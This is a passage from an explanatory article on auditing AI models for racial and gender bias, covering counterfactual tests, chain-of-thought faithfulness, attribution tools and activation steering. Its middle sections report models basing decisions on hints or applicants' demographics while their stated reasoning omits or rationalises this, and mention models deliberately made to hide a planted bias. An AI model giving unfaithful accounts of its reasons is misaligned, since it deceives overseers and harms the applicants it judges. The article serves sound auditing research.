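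Language models also judge whether the reasoning cites a concept. The judge agreed with human annotators on 84 of 100 samples, and tended to count a passing mention as a stated reason. To measure the effect of such mistakes, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a Gemma model to secretly favour certain applicants. The search caught 34 of 40 planted biases and missed the other six because the judge wrongly marked them as cited.

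For 17 of the 52 biases, the published 95% confidence interval includes zero. Gemma 3 12B's preference for African American names, for instance, is 3.3 points with an interval from −0.2 to 6.8. This casts less doubt on these biases than it normally would, because the intervals come from a formula for two separate groups, which ignores the pairing and makes them too wide. The published interval for the religion effect is 0.4 to 7.0 points, but the p-value from the paired test implies roughly 2.2 to 5.2.

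Some of the reported effect sizes may still be too large. Arcuschin and colleagues describe their effects as lower bounds because the strict tests miss borderline cases. Those missed cases are a good reason to think there are more biases than they found, but not that each one is larger than measured. Effects that only just pass a strict test tend to be overestimates, since they often pass partly by chance.

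Randomness also makes the citation rates hard to interpret. The audited models answered each version once, with settings that allow the answer to vary, so some decisions would have flipped without any edit. In the example with 60 and 30 flips, random flips should be about equally common in both directions, so as many as 60 of the 90 could be random. A model that reported its reasons accurately would then cite the concept only in the other 30 cases, for a citation rate of 33%. The 12.4% for religion therefore does not mean that Claude Sonnet 4 left out its real reason in the remaining 87.6% of cases.

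A model that openly relies on race can also pass, because the search covers only reliance that goes unmentioned. In admissions, step 5 removed 87% of the concepts for Grok 4.1 Fast before they were tested for an effect on the model's decisions, and the search then reported no unverbalized biases in it. An auditor should also test the removed concepts.

### Starting from strange answers or from errors

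Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, start from the model's answers instead of its inputs. Their system collects 30 answers to each prompt. A language model then flags unexpected behaviour and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a small computer function in 26 of 30 answers. After the system renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

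Repeating each prompt 30 times largely solves the problem of random flips, and an investigation costs only $1 to $2. The screening step is less suited to finding bias, because one rejected loan application doesn't look strange by itself. An auditor would have to change that step to compare similar applicants.

An auditor can search an image classifier's errors for patterns, a method called slice discovery. A slice is a group of inputs that share a recognisable attribute and on which the model does badly. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) describes the usual procedure, which is to represent each image as a list of numbers, cluster similar images, and rank the clusters by the model's accuracy on them. Many methods take the numbers from the audited model's next-to-last layer, which requires white-box access. Others use a separate model trained on images and text, which can also describe each cluster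 in words. *LADDER* (2024) uses a language model to reason about the errors and propose the biases behind them.

Slices can involve combinations of attributes that nobody would think to list. In one example from *Trust through Transparency* (Moayeri, 2025), a classifier's accuracy fell from 86.2% to 41.9% on images that an automatic tagger had labelled with all three of "hang", "black" and "branch". Accuracy also fell for each tag on its own. A related method in the same dissertation sorts images by how strongly they activate one of a network's features. It exposed a racial bias in a hair-colour classifier.

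However, slices can mislead because the search selects for errors. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) warns that a model often does badly on a slice but not on the whole group the slice seems to represent. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of 500 X-rays that show a pacemaker. A slice containing all 50 errors and 50 of the correct cases would have 50% accuracy, making pacemakers look like a serious problem. To check, the auditor should collect every image with the attribute from new data, then compare error rates for images with and without it among patients with the same diagnosis.

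Slice discovery also depends on the labels, so it would probably have missed the bias in the health-care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, where the label itself was the problem.

### Why a plausible reason may not be the operative one

A chain of thought can be relevant, accurate and even necessary for reaching the answer, and still omit something that influenced the decision. In one pair from Arcuschin and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash assessed the same student, with perfect grades and an SAT score of 1130, once as Christopher and once as Christina. It called Christopher's score a "significant hurdle" and rejected him. It called Christina's extracurricular activities "exceptional", suggested that the score might not reflect her ability, and admitted her. Either assessment would seem reasonable to someone who read only that file. A single pair could differ by chance, but over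 1,290 applications the model admitted women 4.3 percentage points more often, and it cited gender in 10.9% of the cases where the decision flipped.

The standard test for such omissions comes from Turpin and colleagues (2023), whose work is summarised in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). They added cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that models often followed the cue without mentioning it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) notes that models pushed towards a wrong answer still wrote detailed justifications for it. It also describes a model that was given a hint that the answer was 4. An analysis of the model's internals showed that it worked backwards from the hint and produced an intermediate value of 0.8 so that the calculation would end at 4.

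The same thing happens with social stereotypes. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research on BBQ, a test for stereotyped answers, in which models often justified such answers without mentioning the feature that influenced them. Searching the reasoning for prejudiced remarks is therefore not enough. For *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026), three researchers annotated 257 chains of thought and found that explicit gender bias was one of several behaviours that accompanied biased answers.

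### Evidence from newer reasoning models

Reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, disclose more of what influenced their answers than older models do, but still leave out a good deal. Young gave 12 of them 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints pointing to a wrong answer. In the 10,276 cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, it acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 69.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% between models and depended little on model size.

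Acknowledgment also depended on the kind of hint. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. The measured rate also varied with the judge. One method of classifying the reasoning gave Qwen3.5-27B a rate of 68.3% and another gave 98.9%, so an auditor should not compare disclosure rates from studies that used different judges.

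A model's final answer reveals much less than the reasoning before it. In a rougher keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. An auditor who sees only what users see can therefore miss most of these signs.

Hints about an answer key are easy to recognise and describe, but in a real application a model usually has to infer race or gender from a name or a list of activities. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to this in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They gave 15 reasoning models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, either directly or through emails or browsing records from which the model could infer them. They then checked whether the reasoning included an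 explicit decision to tailor the answer to the preference.

All 15 models stated this less often when they had to infer the preference, and also when the information came from a software tool, such as an email search, instead of the user's message. Among cues that the models rated as equally clear, the gap between stated and inferred preferences was still 13 to 14 percentage points, so difficulty in reading the cues doesn't fully explain it. Only 43% to 58% of the answers that took a side followed the preference, so some of the matching answers may have been coincidences with nothing to disclose.

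Gema and colleagues also tested whether another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, could detect the tailoring. It reached an AUC of 0.71 to 0.73 when given the prompt, the reasoning and the final answer. The reasoning added only 0.01 to 0.02 to the AUC when the preference was in the user's message, and nothing measurable when it came from a tool. Instructing the models to explain how each source had shaped their answers did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap in disclosure between the user's message and the tool in seven models and widened it in four. In some of the seven, the gap narrowed because disclosure got worse for the user's message.

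These experiments used hints and preferences, so their percentages don't transfer directly to race or gender. Arcuschin and colleagues used loan applications to test whether reasoning training helps, comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one built from the same base. Each had three unverbalized biases. The search had excluded concepts that the models cited, which made up 97.0% of the significant concepts for the reasoning model and 97.2% for the ordinary one. These figures are probably a poor guide to how often the models cite demographic attributes, since many of the concepts were ordinary lending criteria that any model would mention. Still, the comparison gives no reason to expect that a reasoning model will disclose a demographic bias.

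### What a cited or uncited attribute shows

When a model's stated reasons mention an attribute, an auditor can tell that the model detected it, but not whether it affected the decision. For example, Grok 4.1 Fast's reasons sometimes mentioned a loan applicant's background and described it as "irrelevant to financial underwriting". That remark doesn't prove the decision was fair, because a model's account of what influenced it can be wrong. The auditor learns even less when the reasons omit the attribute, because the model may have used it without mentioning it or cited a proxy instead.

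The reasoning becomes more informative alongside a counterfactual test.

| | The reasoning cites the attribute as a reason | The reasoning does not cite it |
|---|---|---|
| **Changing the attribute shifts decisions** | The model depends on it, and someone reading the reasoning could notice | The model depends on it, and reading the reasoning would not reveal this |
| **No measurable shift** | The stated reason may have had no effect, or the effect was too small to detect | No sign of dependence, down to the smallest effect the test could detect |

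The auditor should save the full reasoning for both versions of each application and compare how it treats the same facts. In the loan test, the auditor would count how often the reasoning describes the same debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying for applicants of each religion. A consistent difference would suggest that the model applies the debt criterion unevenly, and the auditor could then vary the ratio to measure how much more debt the model accepts from one group than from the other.

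## Using explanations of predictions to look for bias

A language model can write out reasons for a decision, but a scoring model or image classifier gives only a number or a label. Auditors use explanation tools to try to work out afterwards what that output depended on. The four kinds they usually meet first are feature attribution, concept scores, training-example ranking and partial dependence plots. All four can help confirm a bias the auditor already suspects, but they are much less reliable for finding one nobody has thought of.

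### Feature attribution

Feature attribution assigns each part of an input a number for how much it contributed to the output. In a linear model, this number is the feature's weight times its value. Suppose a résumé screener adds 0.1 to an applicant's score for each year of experience and subtracts 0.3 for attending a women's college. An applicant with six years of experience who attended a women's college would have attributions of +0.6 and −0.3. An auditor checking for gender bias would look for attributions like the −0.3.

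A neural network has no single weight for each input, so the tools have to estimate. Occlusion blanks out a word or a patch of an image and records how far the score moves. Gradient methods calculate how much the score F would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. If F is already near its maximum, the gradient can be close to zero even for an important pixel. Integrated gradients gets around this by adding up the gradients along a path from a blank input x̄ to the real input x:

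attribution = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

For images, the result is a heatmap. If a model is supposed to detect fluid in the lungs, a heatmap that highlights the hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray is a warning sign. Reliance on race is harder to spot, because a heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what it is. Gichoya and colleagues found that most parts of an X-ray carry information about race, so a heatmap that highlights the lungs could mean that the model responds to fluid, to race or to both.

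### Concept scores

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) measures a model's sensitivity to a concept that the auditor chooses. To test whether a classifier associates nurses with women, the auditor collects pictures of women and of men, runs them through the model, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The classifier's weights give a concept direction v. For each picture of a nurse, with activations h, TCAV then computes the directional derivative

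S = ∇F_nurse(h) · v

S is the slope of the "nurse" score in the direction of "woman", v. If the slopes along two activations are 0.4 and −0.1, and v is (0.6, 0.8), then S = 0.24 − 0.08 = 0.16, so a tiny step of size ε towards "woman" raises the score by about 0.16ε. The TCAV score is the share of nurse pictures for which S is positive. If the model relies on gender, the auditor hopes to see a much higher TCAV score for "woman" than for "man" or for directions made from random pictures.

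The TCAV score ignores how strongly the output depends on a concept, so a model that depends only slightly on gender can still score 100%. Steering, a successor to TCAV, measures how much the output changes.

### Training-example ranking

This method looks for the training examples that did most to produce a given prediction. Influence functions estimate how the error ℓ on a test case x_t would change if training example x_i counted for slightly more:

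I(x_t, x_i) = −∇ℓ(x_t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x_i)

The gradients are with respect to the model's weights, and H describes the curvature of the training error. A large negative value means that counting the training example more heavily in training would reduce the error on the test case, usually because fitting either one changes the model's weights in the same way.

Suppose the screener rejects a graduate of a women's college. The college is a likely reason if the most influential examples are rejected graduates of women's colleges whose experience is very different from the applicant's, and a less likely one if they are people from many colleges with similar experience.

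### Partial dependence plots

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average output changes as one input changes. For input j, the tool sets everyone's value to v, leaves their other inputs alone and averages the results:

PD(v) = (1/n) × Σᵢ f(xᵢ with input j set to v)

If a screener marks down older applicants, the auditor would hope to see a curve that falls with age. But the curve averages over applicants, which can hide a bias. If the score rises by 0.01 per year of age for men and falls by 0.01 for women, and there are equal numbers of each, the curve is flat. An individual conditional expectation plot, which draws one curve per applicant, would reveal the split.

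Correlated inputs cause two further problems. To find the average at age 25, the tool sets every applicant's age to 25, even for those with 30 years' experience. The training data contains no 25-year-olds with that much experience, so the model's outputs for them are arbitrary, but they still affect the curve. The plot also misses effects that run through another input. If a model adds 0.02 to the score for each year of experience and ignores gender, its plot for gender is flat. But if women in the applicant pool have three fewer years of experience on average, their scores are 0.06 lower on average. Whether that gap is unfair depends on the job, but the gender plot doesn't show it.

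Hansen and Loftus (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Auditing*, simulated a similar case with 2,000 job seekers. Experience grew with age at different rates for the two genders, and the chance of an interview rose with age for one gender and fell for the other. Only 23% of one gender applied, against 63% of the other, so the training data misrepresented the population. When a model received only experience as an input, its plot could show nothing about gender. Hansen and Loftus recommend examining combinations of attributes. They also doubt that any method limited to inputs and outputs can support a valid audit without knowledge of where the data came from. That seems too strong for counterfactual pairs, which can show that a name affects decisions without that knowledge.

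### A tag, a stripe and a blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested the first three kinds of explanation on models with known defects. The models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, or identified dog breeds. The researchers created each defect by adding a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class. In the bone-age task, for example, they pasted the tag onto X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

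They checked that each model had learned the shortcut by computing a spurious score. For a signal c linked to class j, it is

P(the model predicts j after c is added | it did not predict j before)

A model counted as spurious if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if the score was below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. Because this test is counterfactual, the researchers knew what each model relied on before looking at any explanation.

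The explanations were then assessed with three measures. For heatmaps, each measure is a visual similarity score, where 0.2–0.4 means weak similarity and above 0.75 means high similarity. The table gives the range of scores across the three tasks for three gradient-based methods.

| Measure | Heatmaps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal detection | Spurious model on images with the signal, against an ideal map of the signal alone | 0.47–0.79 | 0.13–0.31 |
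| Cause for concern | Spurious and normal models, on images without the signal | 0.32–0.42 | 0.22–0.38 |
| False alarm | Spurious and normal models, on images with the signal | 0.45–0.68 | 0.33–0.56 |

When the signal was known and visible, the heatmaps highlighted it. They mostly did not highlight the blur, even on blurred images. The blur result is less certain, because an appendix table for what appears to be the same comparison gives much higher figures for blur on bone age (0.49–0.92).

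The cause-for-concern measure covers the case of an auditor who doesn't know about the tag and so looks only at ordinary images. A high value would mean the defective model's heatmaps look normal. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps give no warning of an unknown signal, but values of 0.32–0.42 mean the maps differed noticeably from a normal model's. The better argument for their conclusion is that a real auditor has no normal model to compare with, and a different-looking heatmap of an untagged hand does not point to a tag.

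False alarms were a serious problem. Normal models ignored the tag, but their heatmaps still matched the ideal map of the tag with scores of 0.41–0.77, almost the same range as for models that relied on it. A fourth method, guided backpropagation, had the best detection scores for the tag (0.76–0.88), but its maps for spurious and normal models were also very similar (0.64–0.75 on untagged images). Earlier research had found that methods of this type respond little to what a network's later layers have learned.

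When the researchers tested the spurious concepts by name, TCAV detected the tag and the stripe but missed the blur, and it gave no false positives. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores of spurious and normal models did not differ significantly. A related method finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and failed on the stripe and the blur.

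Training-example ranking worked for all three signals if the auditor started from an image that contained the signal, because the top-ranked examples then tended to contain it too. However, a common quality check would make a defective model look more trustworthy, because the share of top-ranked examples from the correct class went up in the spurious models.

### The blinded study

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Answers ranged from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants knew that the model might rely on spurious signals, and the others had not been told. The table gives the median answers.

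| Explanation | Normal model, blinded | Normal model, informed | Spurious model, blinded | Spurious model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only informed participants who saw TCAV scores rejected the spurious model. Explanations lowered blinded participants' median rating from 4 to 3, but a 3 is neutral and would not stop a deployment. Those who saw training examples also gave the normal model a 3, so their ratings did not distinguish it from the spurious model.

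### Information that people may not see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations can contain plenty of information about unknown signals even if people don't notice it. They trained 100 clean models and another 100 to rely on a planted square, stripe or noise pattern, then trained a classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of model it came from. The divergence score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from models not used to train it, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

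On simple drawings of flat shapes, heatmaps scored 0.72–0.83 and influential training examples scored 0.80–0.89. On pictures of three-dimensional shapes, heatmaps scored 0.99–1.00. Heatmaps scored at least 0.98 even on those pictures that lacked the planted signal and came from a class unconnected with it, where a person would see nothing unusual.

The reply also shows that the earlier similarity measures mean little without a baseline. Heatmaps of random noise scored 0.97 for known signal detection, although they contained no information about the model. This objection doesn't affect the blinded study.

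The result is of limited use to an auditor. The classifier had learned from 70 models that relied on the same signal it later had to detect, so the signal was unknown only in that nobody pointed it out in the image. Someone who can build 100 models that rely on a hospital tag already suspects the tag, and could instead add it to some X-rays and count how many predictions change. Cardozo and colleagues show that the information exists in toy images, but they do not provide a way to extract it from a hospital's model when the shortcut could be anything.

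### How much bias?

An auditor also needs to know how large a bias is, which the older tools measure poorly. *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (2020) trained classifiers to distinguish doctors from nurses, varying the share of men among the doctors and keeping the share of women among the nurses equal to it. It compared the gap in accuracy between subgroups with two signs of bias: the difference between the TCAV scores for men and women, and the share of Grad-CAM heatmaps that focused on gendered features such as the face or hair.

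| Men : women among doctors in training | Accuracy gap (points) | TCAV difference (points) | Heatmaps on gendered features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0 | 19.4 | 44.0 | 19% |
| 3 : 1 | 3.7 | 37.5 | 20% |
| 1 : 1 | 2.0 | 6.5 | 16% |
| 1 : 3 | 9.2 | 32.5 | 18% |
| 0 : 1 | 25.9 | 34.5 | 19% |

TCAV distinguished the balanced model from the others, but the difference in its scores was larger for an accuracy gap of 3.7 points than for one of 25.9. TCAV would be expected to estimate the size of a bias poorly, because it counts how many slopes are positive and ignores how steep they are. Another problem was that most of the concept pictures showed white people, so the "gender" direction partly measured race. The heatmaps hardly changed between models.

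### A correct explanation can still hide a proxy

Better attributions would not solve every problem. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler et al., 2023), 350 people judged loan applicants with the help of a biased model that predicted on-time repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women. The model was a logistic regression, so its feature contributions could be computed exactly from its weights.

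When the model used gender itself, a chart of these contributions helped people notice the unfairness. When it used the applicant's college, with attendance at a women's college as a proxy for gender, the chart made no significant difference to how fair people thought the model was. In both cases, people who saw the chart approved fewer women than people who didn't, perhaps because an explanation makes a prediction easier to rationalise. Approvals of women rose when Goyal and colleagues combined the chart with a warning about the bias. An auditor should therefore read such a chart alongside the list of suspected proxies drawn up before testing.

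### What has changed since 2022

Newer methods have made the most progress with signals that people can't see. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) ranks image regions by their average attribution across a whole test set for three models: the audited model, a model that predicts sex, and a baseline trained for the audited task on balanced data. It then measures how closely the audited model's ranking follows the sex predictor's, after controlling for what both share with the baseline.

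The models for faces and chest X-rays were trained on 10,000 images, of which only 50 broke the link between sex and the label. The partial correlation was 0.76 to 0.97. On the X-rays, it fell towards zero as more of these exceptions were added. In one of the two X-ray networks, the AUC of a probe for sex barely changed, from 0.924 for the most biased model to 0.909 for the balanced one. The comparison of heatmaps therefore followed the model's use of sex more closely than the probe did.

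Achara and colleagues also reduced the influence of the regions they had identified. This raised worst-group accuracy from 21% to 75% in one face classifier, but accuracy changed little in the X-ray models (26% to 30%, and 35% to 33%), probably because the signs of sex are spread across the image. The method needs a named attribute, balanced training data and aligned images. Anyone who has these could also measure worst-group accuracy directly, so the method is mainly useful for locating the shortcut.

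In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) used attribution to look for bias in language models that classified online comments as hate speech or not. They compared the attribution on words naming a race, gender or religion with the change in the model's confidence when they swapped in another group. In one test of 4,000 predictions, confidence changed by an average of 5.02 points in the half with the highest attributions on these words and by 0.09 points in the other half. Asking a larger language model, GPT-OSS-120B, to pick out the biased predictions worked less well, with changes of 4.42 points for those it flagged and 2.35 for the rest.

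But attribution was unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models. Swapping the words and measuring the change did better, often with less computation. Wang and colleagues also left out models that reason before answering, because attribution mostly pointed to the reasoning steps instead of the original comment. This limits how far the results apply to current reasoning models.

Researchers have made some progress on measuring how much a model relies on a shortcut. *Hide and Seek* (2026) varied the strength of a planted shortcut from 0% to 100% and found that its concept attributions tracked the model's growing reliance on it, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two image datasets. An older concept method did not track it consistently. Attributions that correlate with reliance can rank versions of a model, but they don't show how many people any one version would wrongly reject.

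Work on unknown signals challenges the 2022 conclusion most directly. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) looks for sounds that recur in the explanations of many predictions. It clearly identified three of four planted shortcuts that the classifiers had learned, described the fourth only as a continuous sound instead of wind, and raised no false alarms. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) similarly combines heatmaps across images, and detected shortcuts that appeared in few images and barely affected accuracy. Looking for patterns across many explanations therefore seems more promising than inspecting them one by one. But these shortcuts were distinct sounds or objects, and a diffuse trace of race in an X-ray may not form a pattern that anyone can name.

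### When explanations are worth using

Explanations are most useful for confirming a specific suspicion about a visible feature. For example, an auditor who suspects that a screener penalises women's colleges could proceed as follows.

1. Choose inputs that contain the suspected feature, and explain the outcome it should favour. A heatmap of an untagged X-ray, or an explanation for the wrong class, can miss a strong dependence.
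2. Run the same tool on a model known not to use the feature, such as one trained on balanced data. If its explanations highlight the feature just as strongly, the tool is giving a false alarm.
3. Combine explanations from many cases, and test whether the feature's importance exceeds what random regions or concepts would give.
4. Change the feature and count the decisions that flip. Report this count as the size of the effect, not the attribution or the TCAV score.
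5. If the explanations don't mention the feature, record that the tool found nothing, and keep testing. The signal may be invisible or spread across many inputs, and a provider can train a model so that its explanations look innocent.

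## Changing race or gender inside the model

An auditor with white-box access can change how the model represents race or gender and count the decisions that change as a result, whereas explanation tools describe a prediction without changing the model. Changing the representation works even for inputs that nobody can edit convincingly. It may also catch proxies the auditor did not list, because a first name, a hobby and a turn of phrase can all affect the same internal representation.

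The two tests, steering and neutralising, both need a concept direction. Steering pushes the activations along that direction and measures how quickly the output changes. Neutralising moves everyone's activations to the same point along the direction and checks whether the gap between groups closes.

### Finding a concept direction

A concept direction, as described earlier, is the difference between a model's average activations on two contrasting sets of inputs. For gender, with the activations h taken at one layer, it is

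v = mean(h for women) − mean(h for men)

Dividing v by its length gives u, which has the same direction and a length of 1. Suppose one layer of a résumé screener holds two numbers, which average (3, 1) for women and (−1, 1) for men. Then v is (4, 0) and u is (1, 0), so only the first number differs by gender on average.

The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets share, but any other difference between them also becomes part of the direction. Suppose the second number stands for experience and the women in the sample have more of it, so their average is (3, 2). Now v is (4, 1) and u is about (0.97, 0.24). If a screener scores people only on experience, with weights (0, 1), its score would rise by 0.24 points for each unit of steering along this "gender" direction. Using matched pairs of texts that differ only in gender reduces this risk.

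Cyberey and colleagues refine the subtraction by giving more weight to texts that the model associates strongly with one gender and by measuring all activations relative to the average for neutral texts. Their gender texts contain stereotyped traits as well as words like "she", so that the direction would also capture the model's implicit associations.

### Steering and neutralising

If the model's score is a weighted sum w · h, steering with strength α along u gives

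w · (h + αu) = w · h + α(w · u)

The slope of the score against steering strength is w · u, where w is the vector of weights and u is the steering direction. With weights (0.5, 1), an applicant whose activations are (3, 1) scores 0.5 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 2.5, and each unit of steering along (1, 0) adds 0.5. The remaining layers of a real network don't compute a simple weighted sum, so auditors try several steering strengths and fit a line to the outputs.

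Neutralising replaces the applicant's position along u with the midpoint b between the two group averages:

b = ½ (u · mean for women + u · mean for men)

h′ = h − (u · h − b)u

In the example, the group averages along u are 3 and −1, so b is 1. The activations (3, 1) become (1, 1) and the score falls from 2.5 to 1.5. A man with the same experience has activations (−1, 1) and a score of 0.5, which the edit changes to (1, 1) and 1.5. The 2-point gap disappears and the average score stays the same.

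This method is called affine editing. The simpler alternative, zero ablation, sets the position to 0 instead of the midpoint. Both applicants would then score 1, which would close the gap but lower the average by half a point. Neither would get an interview if the cut-off were 1.2. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, chose affine editing because zero ablation left some models unable to give a valid answer. They also rescaled each component of the direction by its usual spread and applied the edit at every layer and word position.

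Both methods are related to concept erasure, which aims to prevent a linear classifier from detecting an attribute in a model's activations. The LEACE method does this by making the groups' average activations identical. Kim and colleagues did something similar when they subtracted race and sex from X-ray models' activations.

Steering and neutralising can give different answers about the same model. When the model is close to linear and the groups differ only along u, the gap between them is

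gap ≈ slope × distance between the groups along u

In the example, the gap is 0.5 × 4 = 2. If real applicants differed by only 0.1 along u, the slope would still be 0.5, but the gap would be 0.05 and neutralising would change almost nothing. A steep slope therefore shows that the model could treat groups differently, but the size of any actual gap also depends on how far apart real applicants are along u.

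### Hiring prompts with realistic details

Karvonen and Marks used both counterfactual pairs and neutralising to study hiring. They gave language models 111 real IT résumés, changed the names and pronouns to signal race and gender, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination.

With simple prompts, the models showed little bias. The researchers then added details that an employer might include, such as the company's name, its locations and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. The table shows the racial gap in interview rates in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. Positive numbers mean the model favoured Black candidates. The last column shows how much the edit lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

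| Model | Simple prompt | Realistic prompt | Realistic prompt, race and gender neutralised | Change in MMLU score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | −0.10 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | −3.71 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | −1.11 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | −0.48 |

The commercial models behaved similarly. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no. Asking for brief reasoning first removed most of the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gender gaps were usually smaller and favoured women.

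Meta's description of its culture mentions diversity, which might have explained the direction of the bias. But when the researchers deleted those passages, the gaps stayed about the same size. A description of Palantir's culture, for a job in Texas, also produced gaps in favour of Black and female candidates.

College names worked as proxies for race. The researchers removed candidates' names from the résumés and added membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The gap in favour of the historically Black colleges reached 7.6 points. Colleges also differ in prestige and location, so this gap alone doesn't show that the models were responding to race. The edit is better evidence because it cut the gap to about 2 points or less in every model, even though its race direction came from a separate set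 of invented scenarios that signalled race through people's names.

The edit brought every average gap below 2.5 percentage points, but gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in an average over four instructions. Under one instruction, Gemma-3 12B chose women for interviews 3.6 points more often than men before the edit and 5.4 points more often after it. Under another, its college gap changed from 8.6 points in favour of the historically Black colleges to 4.5 points in favour of the others.

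The edit also changed how many candidates got an interview. In Gemma-3 12B, under the realistic prompt, it raised the interview rate from 58.6% for Black candidates and 48.3% for White candidates to about 67% for both. Closing the gap doesn't require raising both rates, so the edit must have altered something else that affects the decision. With simple prompts, no model's overall rate changed by more than 1.8 points.

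The edit requires access to the activations, so the researchers could apply it only to the four open models. They could not test whether neutralising would close the gaps in GPT-4o or Claude.

### An audit in six steps

Cyberey and colleagues use steering to build a complete audit. For a lender's credit model, it works like this:

1. **Describe the setting.** Record who uses the model, what information about applicants it receives and what it outputs.
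2. **State the requirements.** Here the ratings should not depend on gender, and the auditor sets the largest slope that still counts as negligible.
3. **Write the test inputs.** Turn applicants' records into realistic prompts, and remove gender or set it to "unknown".
4. **Extract the direction.** Use separate texts about gender, and choose the layer and scale on texts held out for that purpose.
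5. **Steer.** Move each applicant's activations to a neutral point, then push them by different amounts towards "male" and "female", recording the output each time.
6. **Check compliance.** Fit a line through the outputs and compare its slope with the threshold from step 2.

The formula in step 5 is

h′ = h − [(h − h₀) · u]u + λv

where h₀ is the average activation for neutral texts. The term in square brackets removes any gender signal already present in the application. The researchers then use 11 values of λ from −1 to 1, with v scaled so that this range matches the strength of the gender signal in their held-out texts. Because the range is 2 units wide, a slope of 5 points means a difference of about 10 points between the two ends.

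The researchers tested the method on four invented tasks: criminal trials, credit scoring, college admissions and medical exam questions. Changing the input had little effect on Llama 3.1's credit ratings, described earlier, while steering had a much larger one. The gap was largest for Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts. In the trial task, adapted from the dialect study by Hofmann and colleagues, switching the defendant's words from standard to African American English raised the conviction rate by 2.9 percentage points, but steering towards "Black" gave a slope of 19.7 points.

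For Fin-Llama3, a finance model, input tests and steering found gender bias in opposite directions. Stating the applicant's gender made "bad" ratings 1.1 points more likely for women, while steering gave a slope of 3.7 points against men. In the admissions and medical tasks, where input tests found little bias, most steering results were also below 1 point.

### Internal representations of competence

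Instead of changing race or gender directly, an auditor can check whether they affect another concept that matters for the decision. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, studied how three small language models represent a user's expertise. They subtracted the average activations for sentences by novices from those for sentences by experts, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years." They then measured how far a prompt's activations lay along the resulting direction u:

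expertise score = h · u

Their first experiment used 2,000 work-related questions from 20 occupations. After each question they added a short description of the user, such as "For reference, I'm a woman". They compared the expertise score with the reading level of the model's answer, calculated from sentence length, word length and the share of uncommon words. Steering towards "expert" made the answers harder to read, so the direction affected the output. The score also rose when the user had a relevant job.

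Race, gender and income changed the expertise score, although they should have made no difference. Gemma-2-2B gave White and Black users higher scores than Hispanic and Asian users. Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users and low ones to White men, so the differences did not always match familiar stereotypes. Reading level varied with income but hardly at all with race or gender.

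One figure caption in the paper appears to contradict this, because it reports no significant differences by race or gender. The figure covers both expertise scores and reading levels, but the caption fits only the reading levels. According to the main text and an appendix on combinations of race and gender, reading levels stayed fairly stable while expertise scores differed substantially.

The second experiment used the same IT résumés as Karvonen and Marks, with simpler prompts. Steering changed the hiring rates considerably:

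| Model | Steered towards "novice" | No steering | Steered towards "expert" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
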